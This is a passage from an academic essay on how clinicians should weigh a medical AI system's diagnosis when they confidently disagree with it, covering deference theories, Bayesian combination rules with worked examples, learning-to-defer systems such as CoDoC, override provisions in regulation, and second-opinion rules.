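The rule is not quite consistent with the view behind it. A user who weighs all her evidence should count her own reasons every time, but under the rule she defers whenever no exception applies. In a confident disagreement, though, an exception usually will apply. If the dermatologist is about as reliable as the program, she could reasonably count as the comparably reliable authority who disagrees, although Lange doesn't say whether the user herself can be that authority. If she has examined the man, she probably has reasons that the program lacked. Neither exception applies to a trainee who has looked only at the same photograph, so under Lange's rule she should defer.

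So Lange's position handles a single confident disagreement better than preemptionism does, but it says less about what to do next. A clinician who doesn't defer still has to decide how confident to be. Lange suggests giving the system the missing information and asking again, or weighing one's own reasoning against the system's conclusion, but he doesn't say how much weight to give each. He also thinks that few current systems meet his standard for authority. Narrow medical imaging systems come closest, when they have passed rigorous clinical validation and clinicians have some way to question odd results.

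The idea that only a weaker kind of authority suits professional settings is older than the debate about AI. Ward (2016), in *Expert Testimony, Law and Epistemic Authority*, distinguishes a strong and a weak conception of authority and criticises Zagzebski's defence of a stronger one. He argues that only the weak conception belongs in a courtroom, or anywhere else that people can publicly justify relying on experts. Medicine is plausibly such a place, since a doctor may have to explain to a patient, a colleague or a court why she followed the program.

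### More information or better judgement

Lange's last exception concerns what information the system had, rather than how well it reasons. Ned Hall drew this distinction in *Two mistakes about credence and chance* (2004), a paper about objective chance. A "database expert" deserves deference because she has more information, and an "analyst expert" because she is better at judging what the information supports. A nurse who has looked after a patient for ten years may be a database expert on him, while a visiting professor who has just heard a summary of his case may be an analyst expert.

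The two call for different forms of deference. With a database expert who already has all of one's own information, one can adopt her probability as it stands, which is Elga's complete deference. An analyst expert may lack some of what one knows, and should then be treated as one of his "gurus". If E is all the relevant evidence one has, one should adopt the probability she would give to H on the supposition that E is true:

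P(H | E, and the expert's probability for H given E is x) = x

A professor can supply that probability, because the nurse can tell her about the patient and ask again.

A skin classifier may have been trained on far more photographs than a dermatologist will ever see, which could make it better at analysing them. But it has only one image of this man, while the dermatologist has also touched the lesion and questioned him. The classifier is therefore not a database expert relative to her, meaning a source with more information than she has, so she shouldn't adopt its probability of 0.9 as it stands. If it has no place to enter what she learned, she also can't treat it as a guru, which would mean adopting the probability it gives once her findings are included.

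The dermatologist has to correct the program's probability herself. Of 100 lesions to which a calibrated program gives a 0.9 probability of melanoma, 90 are melanomas and 10 are harmless. Suppose, again with invented figures, that 3 of the melanomas and 7 of the harmless lesions have stayed the same for twenty years. Then 3 of the 10 unchanged lesions are melanomas, so if the man's lesion has not changed either, its probability of being melanoma falls from 0.9 to 0.3. That is still far above the dermatologist's original 0.1 and high enough to justify a biopsy. The lower estimate also depends on the man's memory of a mole he may rarely have looked at.

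When she makes this correction, she must not count the photograph twice. If the program really does read photographs better than she does, her own impression of how the lesion looks shouldn't lower the figure much further. So in a single disagreement, it matters why she is confident. She is challenging the program at the task it does best if she thinks the growth is harmless because of how it looks in the picture, but not if she is relying on what she felt or what the man told her, which are reasons the program's verdict wasn't based on.

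Bjerring and Busch report evidence that such additional information matters. In a study of retinal scans, a system had an error rate of 5.5%, compared with 6.7% and 6.8% for the two best specialists. When the clinicians could also use the patient's history and notes, as they normally would, the gap shrank considerably. A reviewer of Bjerring and Busch's paper suggested that a clinician with less information, such as a junior doctor, might have a greater obligation to rely on the system. Bjerring and Busch find this interesting but set it aside because they assume that future systems will have more information than even expert practitioners.

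Their case for full deference depends on that assumption, which makes the system a database expert as well as a good analyst. The assumption is false for a program that receives only an image. It is closer to true for a language model given a patient's entire record, but even that model has only what somebody wrote down, and a doctor may notice that a patient winces when he sits but never record it.

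### Whether accuracy makes an authority

Ferrario, Facchini and Termine argue in *Experts or Authorities?* (2024) that accuracy alone does not make an AI system an expert or an authority. They rely on virtue epistemology, which explains knowledge and expertise through a thinker's intellectual abilities and character. On their account, AI systems do not have the relation to understanding that an expert must have, and do not show the intellectual abilities an expert needs. *New Publication*, a notice from IBME, a bioethics institute at the University of Zurich, summarises their result as allowing AI systems only weak authority, and only in certain contexts. Kempt and Nagel, who propose seeking a second opinion, also deny that a system can be a peer.

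Ferrario and colleagues do allow for another kind of expert. When a human successfully appropriates a system, which presumably requires more than having access to it, the two form a "hybrid" agent. This agent can be both an expert and an authority, and any duty to defer would be owed to it, not to the software. The proposal is useful to a patient deciding whether to believe a dermatologist who uses the program well. It is less useful to the dermatologist when she and the program disagree, because the hybrid then has no settled opinion to defer to.

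Expertise plausibly requires understanding, which undermines the claim that clinicians should defer to the system because it is an expert. But this has little bearing on what the dermatologist should believe about this lesion. A thermometer has no understanding of temperature, yet Kelly thinks that someone should stop believing her own thermometer when an equally reliable one gives a different reading. If past cases show that the program is usually right when it confidently contradicts her, she has strong evidence for melanoma, whether or not the program understands skin.

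Keren's version of preemptionism may exclude software. As Funer explains it, Keren holds that only someone who responds to reasons can give others a reason that replaces their own. An image classifier doesn't respond to reasons, because a doctor can't put an argument to it. A language model will revise its diagnosis when a doctor objects, but it may do so whether or not the objection is sound, which isn't responding to reasons in Keren's sense.

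Other writers apply a lower standard for authority. Majszak and Sartori (2026), in *AI, Experts, and Epistemic Authority*, reply to a critic that the analogy between AI and human experts was meant to prove only that AI could be a source of epistemic authority and trust, not that it is an expert. They also think AI may be a new kind of case that could be both a scientific instrument and an expert. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes a theory on which you may presume that someone has authority if a rational person would judge them able to reach a more accurate conclusion than you could alone. It adds that people don't usually treat calculators, clocks or maps as authorities in the sense that doctors are, and that a technology can be a legitimate authority for a task when its abilities and limits are sufficiently understood.

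That last condition depends on the program's users rather than the program itself, and it seems the most useful one for a clinic. No one can give a classifier an understanding of disease, but a hospital can find out which lesions the classifier tends to get wrong and tell its dermatologists.

### The doctor's authority and the patient's trust

Even a doctor who ought to adopt the system's diagnosis may have trouble explaining it to her patient. Bjerring and Busch argue for the duty to align, but they spend most of their paper on this problem. In patient-centred medicine, doctor and patient are supposed to share information and reach decisions together. Bjerring and Busch imagine a patient, Mary, whose doctor enters her details into a highly accurate network and learns that she has a 92% likelihood of developing an aggressive breast cancer. He tells her, as the duty requires, but when she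 asks why her risk is so high, he can only cite the network's accuracy. The problem is worse if the network then ranks removing both breasts above a treatment she would much prefer, because she can't find out why it ranked her preferred treatment lower.

They answer London's objection that medicine already relies on poorly understood treatments by saying that a doctor can at least tell the patient about the results of a drug's trials and about the participants, such as their age and sex. But a proper validation study of an AI system would supply the same sort of information. Gerdes, in *Human-centered AI in Healthcare*, similarly argues that rigorous validation can help provide the kind of explanation that patients and doctors need to decide for themselves. Mary still wouldn't know which facts about her produced the 92%.

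Bjerring and Busch leave the conflict between accuracy and shared decisions unresolved. It is most serious under a general policy of deference, where patients would routinely receive diagnoses that no one could explain. In a single confident disagreement, the dermatologist can explain her own diagnosis but not the program's, and this gives her no reason to think that hers is correct. She can still tell the man that she thinks the growth is harmless, that a program with a good record gave the opposite diagnosis, and that a biopsy would settle it. He doesn't need to know how the program works to make an informed choice about the biopsy.

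Funer asks what entitles a doctor to give advice. He describes a gap between medical statistics, which summarise many people, and the patient, who may be an exception. A doctor bridges it by relating each finding to her background knowledge and explaining how it bears on what this patient values. Her expertise enables her to advise the patient, but Funer thinks her advice is legitimate only if the patient could, at least in principle, ask for her reasons and assess them. Advice based on an opaque output that she can't interpret doesn't meet this condition. Funer also rejects treating the system as a separate expert alongside the doctor, because a vulnerable patient would then have to choose between them when they disagreed.

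His argument rests on the premise that advice must come with reasons the patient can question. Funer accepts that this premise is more convincing for some decisions than for others. He would allow opaque systems to support decisions that are "medical in the narrow sense", and asks for more insight into the system as the decision becomes more morally weighty. Whether to take a small sample of skin seems to be a narrowly medical decision, while whether to continue life support, one of his own examples, is clearly a morally weighty one. The doctor also loses authority only on the question for which she adopts the output, so she loses little in one disagreement. If she adopted every output as a matter of policy, she would have few questions left on which to advise.

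Hatherley (2020) argues in *Limits of trust in medical AI* that if AI systems surpass doctors at diagnosis, prognosis and choosing treatments, doctors will have an obligation to defer to them, and authority will pass from the doctor to the machine. Patients would then, in his view, have to rely on something they cannot trust. He cites Bjerring and Busch for the obligation to defer, and also Grote and Berens, although Grote and Berens concluded that deferring lacked support.

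Hatherley illustrates the difference between reliance and trust with a burglar who has noticed that a homeowner leaves at nine every Monday. The burglar relies on her to do so again, but it would be odd to say that he trusts her. A man with a chronic illness, by contrast, trusts the doctor who has supported him for fifteen years. On some accounts Hatherley discusses, trust requires the trusted person to have goodwill or to take one's interests to heart. On others, trusting someone places an obligation on them, and they are to blame if they don't try to meet it. A program has no motives and cannot be blamed, so it meets neither condition.

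Even if Hatherley is right about trust, his conclusion depends on the doctor stepping aside. He concedes that AI would probably have little effect on trust if it remained a tool like a stethoscope, with the patient trusting the doctor who interprets it. The dermatologist is in roughly that position when she disagrees with the program and has to decide what to make of its answer. The man can still trust her, and he trusts her partly to take a good program seriously. If she dismissed its warning without checking and the lesion turned out to be a melanoma, he would have good reason to feel let down by her.

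## How far probability theory says to shift

Probability theory can supply the weights that Lange leaves open, if the clinician knows a few facts about the system and about herself. She treats the system's report as evidence, as she would a blood test, and asks how much more often it would give this report if the patient had disease y than if he had disease x. That number is the likelihood ratio, and Bayes' theorem says how to use it:

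odds on y after the report = odds on y before the report × likelihood ratio

A probability of 0.8 is the same as odds of 4 to 1, and 0.5 is the same as even odds. If she gives y a probability of 0.2 (odds of 1 to 4) and the report has a likelihood ratio of 4, she should move to even odds.

In *Updating on the Credences of Others*, Easwaran, Fenton-Glynn and colleagues (2016) regard this as the correct method but point out that it demands too much of real people. A person would need expectations, in advance, about every probability the other party might report. They count more than 300,000 possibilities for just two claims and two advisers who round their probabilities to the nearest tenth. So they compare the best-known shortcut, averaging, with a rule of their own that multiplies.

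### Averaging and multiplying

Let p be the clinician's probability for x and q the system's probability for x. Averaging gives

new probability of x = w × p + (1 − w) × q

where w is the weight she puts on her own opinion. If w is 1 she ignores the system, and if w is 0 she defers to it fully. Many philosophers take the Equal Weight View to mean a w of one half.

Averaging the two opinions is easy but has some strange consequences. Easwaran and colleagues borrow an example from Christensen, in which a doctor is 97% sure of the right dose of a drug and learns that an equally qualified colleague, working independently, is 96% sure of the same dose. The average is 96.5%, so she would become less sure because her colleague agreed with her. An average can't fall outside the range of the original opinions, even when two people have separate reasons for the same conclusion.

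Averaging can also give different answers depending on the order in which the same information arrives. Suppose the clinician gives y a probability of 0.2, the system gives it 0.8, and a lab result is four times as likely under y as under x. If she averages first, she gets 0.5, and the lab result raises that to 0.8. If the lab result comes first, it raises her probability from 0.2 to 0.5, and averaging with the system's 0.8 gives 0.65.

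The multiplicative rule, which Easwaran and colleagues call Upco (for "updating on the credences of others"), is

new probability of x = pq / (pq + (1 − p)(1 − q))

This rule multiplies the two parties' odds. The order no longer matters, and the two doctors end up 99.9% sure of the dose. Swapping p and q also changes nothing, so the rule treats the parties alike and a supporter of equal weight can accept it. A clinician with no view, whose probability is 0.5, adopts the system's figure unchanged. According to *Updating on the evidence of others* (2024), the rule in effect adds the other party's evidence to one's own, at least for opinions about objective chances.

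It gives the right answer only under three conditions. The two diseases must be equally likely at the start. The parties must have independent evidence, meaning that once you know the patient's true disease, knowing what one party found doesn't help you predict what the other found. And a report of 0.8 must come up four times as often when the diagnosis is right as when it is wrong. A calibrated system meets this last condition if the two diseases are equally common.

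### The 0.8 case with numbers

In Grote and Berens's example, the clinician gives diagnosis x a probability of 0.8, and the system gives diagnosis y a probability of 0.8. Assuming that x and y are the only possible diseases, the system gives x a probability of 0.2. The table shows what the probability of x should be under three sets of invented facts.

| What the clinician knows | x by averaging | x by multiplying |
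|---|---|---|
| x and y are equally common, and both parties are calibrated | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| x is nine times as common as y, and both parties took this into account | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| x and y are equally common, but the system is right only 60% of the time when it reports 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.73 |

When the diseases are equally common, the clinician's odds of 4 to 1 for x and the system's 4 to 1 for y cancel out, and the rules agree.

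The result of 0.1 is more surprising, because it is lower than either party's own figure for x. It is this low because both parties' findings counted against x, even though the clinician still thinks x more likely. Before anyone examined the patient, the odds were 9 to 1 for x. The clinician ended at 4 to 1, so her findings must have divided the odds by 2.25. The system ended at 1 to 4, so its findings must have divided them by 36. Dividing the original odds by both numbers gives odds of 1 to 9, which is a probability of 0.1.

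If x had been the rare disease instead, the same calculation would have put it at 0.9. When both parties are equally confident, the one with the rarer diagnosis has the stronger evidence, because it takes more evidence to reach 0.8 for a disease that few patients have. The plain multiplicative rule does not account for this because it counts the base rate, the share of patients with each disease, once for each party. Easwaran and colleagues correct the rule by dividing out the shared base rate so that it counts only once. In their example, friends in Southern California all know that four days in five are sunny. If one says that the chance of sun on Saturday is 0.8, the others learn nothing new.

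A clinician can't assume that the system started from the base rate in her clinic. Liu, Gallego and Barbieri (2022), in *Incorporating uncertainty in learning to defer algorithms for safe computer-aided diagnosis*, trained a network to identify heart attacks from hospital discharge summaries. They had 6,183 summaries from patients with a heart attack and 51,093 from patients without one, and they cut the larger group to 7,622 to balance the two. This is a common way to help a network learn a rare disease, but the network then learns a base rate of almost one half. If a system trained on equal groups reports 0.8 for y, and only one patient in ten in the clinic has y, the true probability of y is about 0.31. Combining that report with the clinician's 0.8 for x, which does reflect the base rate, gives x a probability of 0.5. If the system's 0.8 had also reflected the base rate, x would have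 a probability of 0.1. So she needs to know which patients the developers trained the system on.

The overconfident system should lower her confidence in x only a little. If it is right 60% of the time when it gives a probability of 0.8, its report multiplies the odds on y by 1.5 (60 divided by 40), not by 4. Her odds on x fall from 4 to about 2.7, a probability of 0.73. A system that was right half the time would give her no reason to change her confidence, and if it was usually wrong, its report of y should make her more confident in x.

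### When both have read the same picture

The calculation that put x at 0.1 treats the clinician's findings and the system's as separate pieces of evidence. That would be reasonable if she had felt the lesion and the system had analysed a photograph. If both looked only at the photograph, the feature that made her slightly less sure of x may be the same one that led the system to y, and multiplying would count it twice. A patch of glare could also mislead them both. When both rely on the same photograph, she has no good reason to go below 0.2, the lower of the two figures.

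Easwaran and colleagues suggest using exponents to shrink the effect of a report when the evidence is partly shared. If the clinician counts the system's evidence at half strength, she divides the odds by 6 (the square root of 36) instead of 36, and x ends at 0.4 instead of 0.1. But one half is a guess, and Easwaran and colleagues say it is an open question whether any simple formula can handle correlation between oneself and an adviser.

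They propose a different rule for people who disagree only about what their shared evidence shows. Two weather forecasters have the same data. Each is certain that the data support a probability of rain of either 0.6 or 0.4, and each is 75% confident that she has read them correctly. If they read the data in opposite ways, one gives rain 0.55 and the other 0.45, and both should move to 0.5 after sharing their estimates. If both give 0.55, both should rise to 0.58, because their agreement is some evidence that each read the data correctly. They should never go above 0.6, however many forecasters agree, because the data don't support more than that. By the same reasoning, if a photograph of a lesion is too blurred to support more than 0.7 for melanoma, a second reader's agreement shouldn't take the dermatologist past 0.7.

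Researchers can measure how strongly people's judgements correlate with a system's. In *Bayesian modeling of human–AI complementarity*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2022) had 145 people sort distorted photographs into 16 everyday categories, such as chairs, boats and bears, and rate their confidence as low, medium or high. Five image classifiers did the same task. The researchers then fitted a statistical model that estimates how accurate each person or classifier is, how informative its confidence is and how closely its judgements correlate with another's. The estimated correlation was around 0.7 between two people and 0.65 to 0.75 between two classifiers, but only about 0.4 between a person and a classifier.

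A classifier's opinion was therefore more independent of a person's opinion than a second person's was. This helps explain why pairing a person with a classifier sometimes worked better than pairing two people, even when the classifier was less accurate than either person. However, a mixed pair outperformed both a pair of people and a pair of classifiers only when its two members were similarly accurate. Using confidence also helped. On the most distorted images, the combined answer was right 74.8% of the time when the model used both parties' confidence and corrected for their typical mistakes, compared with 63.6% when it did neither.

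None of the images were medical, and a computer program combined the judgments, so the experiment doesn't show how well clinicians would combine them. A dermatologist and a classifier trained on dermatologists' opinions may also share more mistakes than a member of the public and a classifier trained to recognise bears. But Steyvers and colleagues do show that researchers can estimate the correlation if they have enough cases with known answers. *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, published in 2025, adapts their model to language models and also estimates the correlation from data.

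### Who is right when they disagree

Even a correct formula gives a bad answer if the clinician enters the system's overall accuracy, because that figure mostly reflects cases where the clinician and the system agree.

Suppose that a clinician and a system each diagnose 1,000 patients who have either x or y. Both are right in 800 cases, only the system in 100, only the clinician in 50, and neither in 50. The system's accuracy is 90% and the clinician's is 85%. They disagree in 150 cases, and the system is right in 100 of them, or two thirds. That share depends on how often the two make the same mistakes, as well as on their accuracy. With the same accuracy figures, the system could be right in every disagreement or in only 60% of them.

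Confidence complicates things further. Suppose both parties were highly confident in 30 of the 150 disagreements, and that these cases went mostly the clinician's way:

| | System right | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|
| Both confident | 12 | 18 |
| All other disagreements | 88 | 32 |

On this record, the clinician's diagnosis is right in 60% of the cases where she and the system confidently disagree, so in such a case she should give it a probability of about 0.6. She doesn't need a rule for combining opinions. She should lower her confidence a good deal, but she shouldn't adopt the system's answer, even though the system is more accurate overall and is right more often than she is across all their disagreements.

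*Three Challenges for AI-Assisted Decision-Making* asks why, ethical and legal reasons aside, a human should be involved when she could follow a more accurate system. In this example, always following the system gives 900 correct diagnoses per thousand patients, while following it except in confident disagreements gives 906, so involving her adds six correct diagnoses.

The numbers are invented, but *Prospective multicenter study using artificial intelligence to improve dermoscopic melanoma diagnosis* found a similar pattern. Dermatologists rated their confidence in each diagnosis from 1 to 5, and researchers compared their balanced accuracy (the average of sensitivity and specificity) with an algorithm's on the same lesions.

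| Dermatologist's confidence | Dermatologists | Algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 0.508 | 0.754 |
| 2 | 0.588 | 0.761 |
| 3 | 0.662 | 0.767 |
| 4 | 0.805 | 0.811 |
| 5 (highest) | 0.899 | 0.820 |

When the dermatologists were least confident, they did hardly better than a coin toss and would have gained a lot by adopting the algorithm's answer. They did better than the algorithm when they were most confident. Because both judged the same lesions, the dermatologists must have been right in more of the disagreements in that high-confidence group, if melanomas and harmless lesions count equally. A dermatologist who is very sure that a growth is harmless therefore has some evidence for staying closer to her own view than to the algorithm's. This evidence isn't decisive, because the group includes lesions on which the algorithm was unsure, and the dermatologists' lead might shrink or disappear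 where the algorithm was confident too.

A disagreement can also be a sign that the clinician is wrong without being a sign that the system is right. *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis* reports a test of ConfiDx, a system built on a language model, on 200 cases. The experts working alone were more accurate than the system. But they were wrong in 28 of the 42 cases where the system's diagnosis differed from theirs, compared with 10 of the 158 where it agreed. The system may also have been wrong in many of those 28 cases, since more than two diagnoses were possible. It also seems to have used the experts' input, so its opinion was not independent. Still, an expert who learned that ConfiDx disagreed with her had good reason to reconsider her diagnosis, even if she had no reason to accept the system's.

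Confident disagreements are rare, so few hospitals will have such a record of them. If the clinician is right in 18 out of 30, her true rate could plausibly be from about 40% to 77%, so the record doesn't establish that she is right more often than the system. She would need about 200 confident disagreements to tell a true rate of 60% from 50% fairly reliably. At 30 per 1,000 patients, that means more than 6,000 patients, each with a biopsy or other follow-up to show who was right.

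### When the decision doesn't depend on who is right

A clinician who can't find out how far to shift may not need to, because a treatment decision depends only on whether the probability is above or below some threshold. Suppose that treating a patient who has y does nine times as much good as treating a patient who doesn't have it does harm. Treatment is worthwhile if the expected good is greater than the expected harm, which means that the probability of y must be above

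harm of unneeded treatment / (harm of unneeded treatment + benefit of needed treatment)

This gives a threshold of 0.1. In the three versions of the 0.8 case, the multiplicative rule gave y a probability of 0.5, 0.9 and 0.27. If the clinician has to decide at once, and treating for y doesn't prevent her from treating x, she should treat for y in all three versions, even at 0.27, where she still thinks x is much more likely. If the treatment is more dangerous and the threshold is 0.4, she should treat at 0.5 and 0.9 but not at 0.27, and then it matters a great deal whether the system is overconfident.

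The dermatologist's threshold for doing a biopsy is lower still. If missing a melanoma is 49 times as bad as doing an unneeded biopsy, the threshold is a 2% probability of melanoma, and even her own estimate of 10% is well above that.

The same reasoning shows when it's worth testing before treating. Suppose needless treatment does 1 unit of harm, and a test that would settle the diagnosis does 0.3 units through pain or delay. If y is 0.5, treating immediately has an expected harm of 0.5, so the test is worth doing. If y is 0.9, the expected harm is only 0.1, and she should treat without testing. But the 0.9 assumes that her evidence and the system's are independent. If they read the same picture and y is really 0.6, treating immediately has an expected harm of 0.4, and she should test first. So if she multiplies as though the evidence were independent, she may skip a test that the patient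 needs.

### Letting a program allocate the cases

The calculations above are too much work for a busy clinician. Some researchers have built programs that decide in advance which cases the system should diagnose and which a clinician should. They call the method "learning to defer", but here the system defers to the human, by passing on the case.

The simplest version refers a case to an expert whenever the system's confidence is low. Liu and colleagues object that deep neural networks are too poorly calibrated for this. Instead, they trained 50 networks on the same task, each from a different random starting point, and measured how much the networks disagreed. This measure is zero when all 50 give the same diagnosis and highest when they split 25 to 25. Another network takes the 50 outputs and two measures of uncertainty, then either gives a diagnosis or refers the patient to an expert.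 A setting in its training controls how readily it refers patients.

Liu and colleagues judged the results by the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if the system finds most of the patients with the disease and raises few false alarms. For heart attacks, a single network scored 0.74. The new method referred 38% of patients to experts and scored 0.88 on the rest, while an earlier method had to refer 55% to reach the same score. Both scores of 0.88 therefore exclude the hardest patients. Liu and colleagues also give scores for all patients, but they calculated those by assuming that the experts are always right.

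On another task, predicting whether patients had any other illnesses, the networks gave many patients the wrong diagnosis with high confidence. Passing on the uncertain cases didn't help, because the mistakes weren't among them. The trained method still raised the score from 0.70 to 0.82 by passing on 49% of patients. This matters for confident disagreements because the system doesn't appear uncertain in those cases.

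The best-known program of this kind is CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues, mostly at Google and DeepMind, describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis* (2022). They designed it to work with any existing diagnostic system without access to its inner workings. CoDoC learns from past cases for which it has the system's score, the clinician's opinion and the true answer, such as a biopsy result. For each possible score, it estimates whether clinicians or the system did better on those cases, then assigns new cases with that score to whichever did better. The hospital chooses how to balance missed disease against false alarms.

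Researchers tested CoDoC on past mammograms from 25,856 British women, 414 of whom had breast cancer confirmed within 39 months. In Britain, two people read each mammogram, and a third may settle a disagreement. When CoDoC passed its doubtful cases to this process, the combination found 68.3% of the cancers, about the same as the 67.6% found by the readers alone. Specificity rose from 96.1% to 96.9%, so false alarms fell from 39 to 31 per 1,000 women without cancer. The average number of human readings per case fell from 2.1 to 0.7. The paper's abstract reports a 25% fall in false alarms, but these figures imply about 20%.

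When CoDoC passed cases to a single reader instead, it could find 72.6% of the cancers, compared with 62.7% for the reader alone and 64.9% for the AI system alone. But at that setting it raised 82 false alarms per 1,000 healthy women, compared with 72 for the reader and 61 for the AI system. The researchers classed this as no worse because their statistical test allowed a difference of up to five percentage points.

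They also tested CoDoC with five commercial systems that screen chest X-rays for tuberculosis, using data from nearly 24,000 people in Bangladesh. CoDoC reduced false alarms for three of the systems but didn't help the two best. To see whether a better program could have helped those two, the researchers trained CoDoC on the same cases they tested it on, which would normally invalidate the results. Even then, it could hardly improve on them. For those two systems, if the score was the only information available, the best policy was to follow the system every time.

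CoDoC doesn't use the clinician's opinion about the current patient, or her confidence in it. Only one of the two diagnoses counts for each patient, so CoDoC avoids confident disagreements instead of resolving them. If the dermatologist has already examined the man and is 90% sure, she can learn from CoDoC how well clinicians usually do when the program's output is 0.9, but not how well they do when they are as sure as she is. Results from Steyvers and colleagues suggest that leaving out human confidence loses useful information. But CoDoC needs few local cases. When the researchers tested a mammogram system on an American population it hadn't been trained on, its accuracy dropped, but 40 local cases were enough for CoDoC to improve on both the system and the clinicians.

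A hospital may also have aims other than accuracy when it divides up its cases. In *Enabling Fairness in Healthcare Through Machine Learning*, Grote and Keeling propose dividing tasks so that no other division would produce better health outcomes, which they take to include patient satisfaction and fairness between groups. On the British mammograms, the system had clearly lower specificity than the reader for women over 70. CoDoC sent more of these women to the reader, even though it had no information about age, but didn't match the reader's specificity for them.

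Researchers have since applied the same idea to other tasks. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a 2025 system that divides liver scans between a model and a radiologist. The radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced scarring, and the model was better at recognising the early stages. Dividing the scans reduced the number radiologists had to assess by 74% to 92%. *Neurosymbolic Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) describes a language model that passes uncertain cases to a clinician with the main reasons for and against a diagnosis, so that she has some evidence to weigh. The paper also warns that clinicians in fast-paced settings are often reluctant to spend time on such exchanges.

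In an emergency, information arrives bit by bit, and whether the clinician or the model is more likely to be right can change within minutes. *DoC* (2026) presents a model that follows a conversation with a patient and, at each point, either commits to a diagnosis or waits for more information. The paper compares the model with one clinician, trained as an emergency medical technician, on 60 recorded dialogues. After 30% of the dialogue, the model was right in 70% of cases and the clinician in 62%. By the end, the clinician was right in 90% and the model in 80%. One clinician and 60 dialogues can't tell us much about clinicians in general, but if the pattern holds, a clinician should give the model's diagnosis more weight early in the conversation than at the end.

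## Rules other than deference: overruling, a second opinion, or leaving the disagreement open

Few hospitals have the records to work out whether the clinician or the AI is usually right when they confidently disagree. Clinicians without such records still have to act, and regulators and philosophers have proposed simpler rules. Some want clinicians to rely on their power to overrule the system, and others want them to ask another doctor. Pozzi and colleagues reject both as general policies and think that some disagreements should stay open.

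### The power to overrule

Laws and professional guidelines on AI mostly protect the clinician's power to reject a system's output. Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires that people overseeing a system that the Act classes as high-risk be able to "disregard, override or reverse the output" in any particular situation. Under the World Health Organization's 2021 guidance on AI for health, clinicians should be able to override a system's decisions. The American Medical Association's 2024 principles recommend that, with few exceptions, medical decisions involve a human who can intervene or override the model.

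Hospitals don't have to comply with Article 14 yet. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the EU had postponed the duties for high-risk systems, to 2 December 2027 for some and 2 August 2028 for others. The later date applies to AI in products already covered by other EU safety laws, which should include most diagnostic devices.

Override provisions give the doctor the final decision, so she can't tell her patient that the program left her no choice. But they don't specify when she should overrule it. Pozzi and colleagues quote an international guideline that says humans should be able to overrule AI predictions "when necessary", and they object that this leaves everything to the user's discretion. A doctor who dislikes algorithms could reject a reliable system and still comply with the guideline.

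This describes the provisions fairly, but it may not be a fault in them. Any useful instruction about when to override would depend on the disease and on the system's record, which a legislature can't know in advance. Pozzi and colleagues also describe overruling as more or less the opposite of deference, though they concede that none of the provisions they quote tells clinicians to overrule a system whenever they disagree with it. They suspect that the provisions leave no room for a doctor to use part of a system's advice, but a doctor who is allowed to disregard the advice can still use part of it.

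A policy of always overruling the system would be easy to reject. In the invented record of 1,000 patients, the clinician and the system disagree on 150, and the system is right on 100 of those. If she always overrules it, she makes the same 850 correct diagnoses as she would without it, so the hospital gains no accuracy from having bought it. Pozzi and colleagues illustrate the danger with the Smiler rollercoaster at Alton Towers, where a human overruled a computerised safety system and five people were seriously injured. They admit that the example isn't medical and that similar incidents with medical AI are poorly documented.

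The idea of "meaningful human control", which began in debates about automated weapons, comes closer to a rule for when clinicians should override a system. In one version, people should override a system that fails to reflect the reasons of those it affects, for instance when it recommends a treatment that conflicts with a patient's values. Pozzi and colleagues accept that such overrides can be well justified. The test is less useful for diagnosis, because a patient's values don't affect whether a lesion is a melanoma.

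### Asking another doctor

The clinician in Grote and Berens's example wondered whether to wake her superior. Kempt and Nagel (2022), in *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, would tell her to consult another doctor. They start from the ways doctors already use second opinions. A patient may ask for one, a doctor may consult a colleague, or the health system may require one automatically, as German breast screening does. They argue that the second doctor should always take as much care as the first. The two opinions then deserve equal weight, and a doctor who still prefers her own has to justify that preference. She can because both doctors have reasons for their diagnoses, and each can try to persuade the other.

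Kempt and Nagel argue that nobody can have a peer disagreement with a diagnostic system, because it responds only to data and can't answer a doctor's objections. (A language model can answer, but it may change its answer even when the objection is unsound.) The doctor could adjust the system's settings until the output looked sensible to her, but the output would then reflect her own assumptions and couldn't serve as a check on them. They don't think explanation tools solve the problem either. LIME, for example, summarises which features of a case mattered most to an output, but the doctor has to draw on her own assumptions to turn that summary into a medical reason. She is left unable to confirm the system's diagnosis or explain why it is wrong, but she shouldn't ignore it.

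A good track record doesn't solve the problem, in Kempt and Nagel's view. Following the system because it is usually right would decide the disagreement in its favour without resolving it. They therefore propose a "rule of disagreement", which works as follows:

1. The physician in charge makes her own diagnosis before she consults the system.
2. The system makes a diagnosis from the evidence about the same patient.
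3. If it agrees with her and is confident enough, she can treat this as confirmation and needs no further opinion.
4. If it contradicts her, she asks a second physician.
5. The two physicians discuss their reasons, and the physician in charge settles the final diagnosis.

Seeking a second opinion from a colleague keeps responsibility with people who can bear it. According to a BMJ blog post on second opinions, a physician in charge who reaches the wrong diagnosis because of a colleague's mistaken opinion isn't the only one to blame.

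Kempt and Nagel support the rule with an analogy. A doctor asks a colleague with an excellent record for a second opinion, and he gives a different diagnosis but dies in an accident before the two can discuss it. Kempt and Nagel say we wouldn't allow the doctor simply to adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because he can no longer bear responsibility for it. The analogy works for responsibility but not for belief, because the colleague's death doesn't make his diagnosis any less likely to be right. The doctor should still become less sure of her own. Likewise, a clinician who follows the rule should become less sure of her diagnosis when the system disagrees, without waiting for the second physician.

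They answer several practical objections. They don't expect doctors to lose their skills, because a doctor still has to make the initial diagnosis. They worry more that doctors will consult the system first, much as some drivers have let partly automated cars drive themselves, and they think professional ethics should forbid this. They accept that the rule reduces the speed that makes AI attractive. Where no doctor is available, they would let laypeople use a suitable system, because the need for some diagnosis outweighs the worry about responsibility.

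A harder problem is that the second doctor may make the same mistake as the first. Suppose the second doctor shares the first doctor's mistake in 60 of the 100 disagreements where the system is right, and agrees with her in 45 of the 50 where she is right. The majority is then right in 40 + 45 = 85 of the 150 cases. That's better than the 50 she gets right by always overruling the system, but worse than the 100 she would get right by always following it. If the second doctor shared only 10 of her mistakes, the majority would be right in 135 cases.

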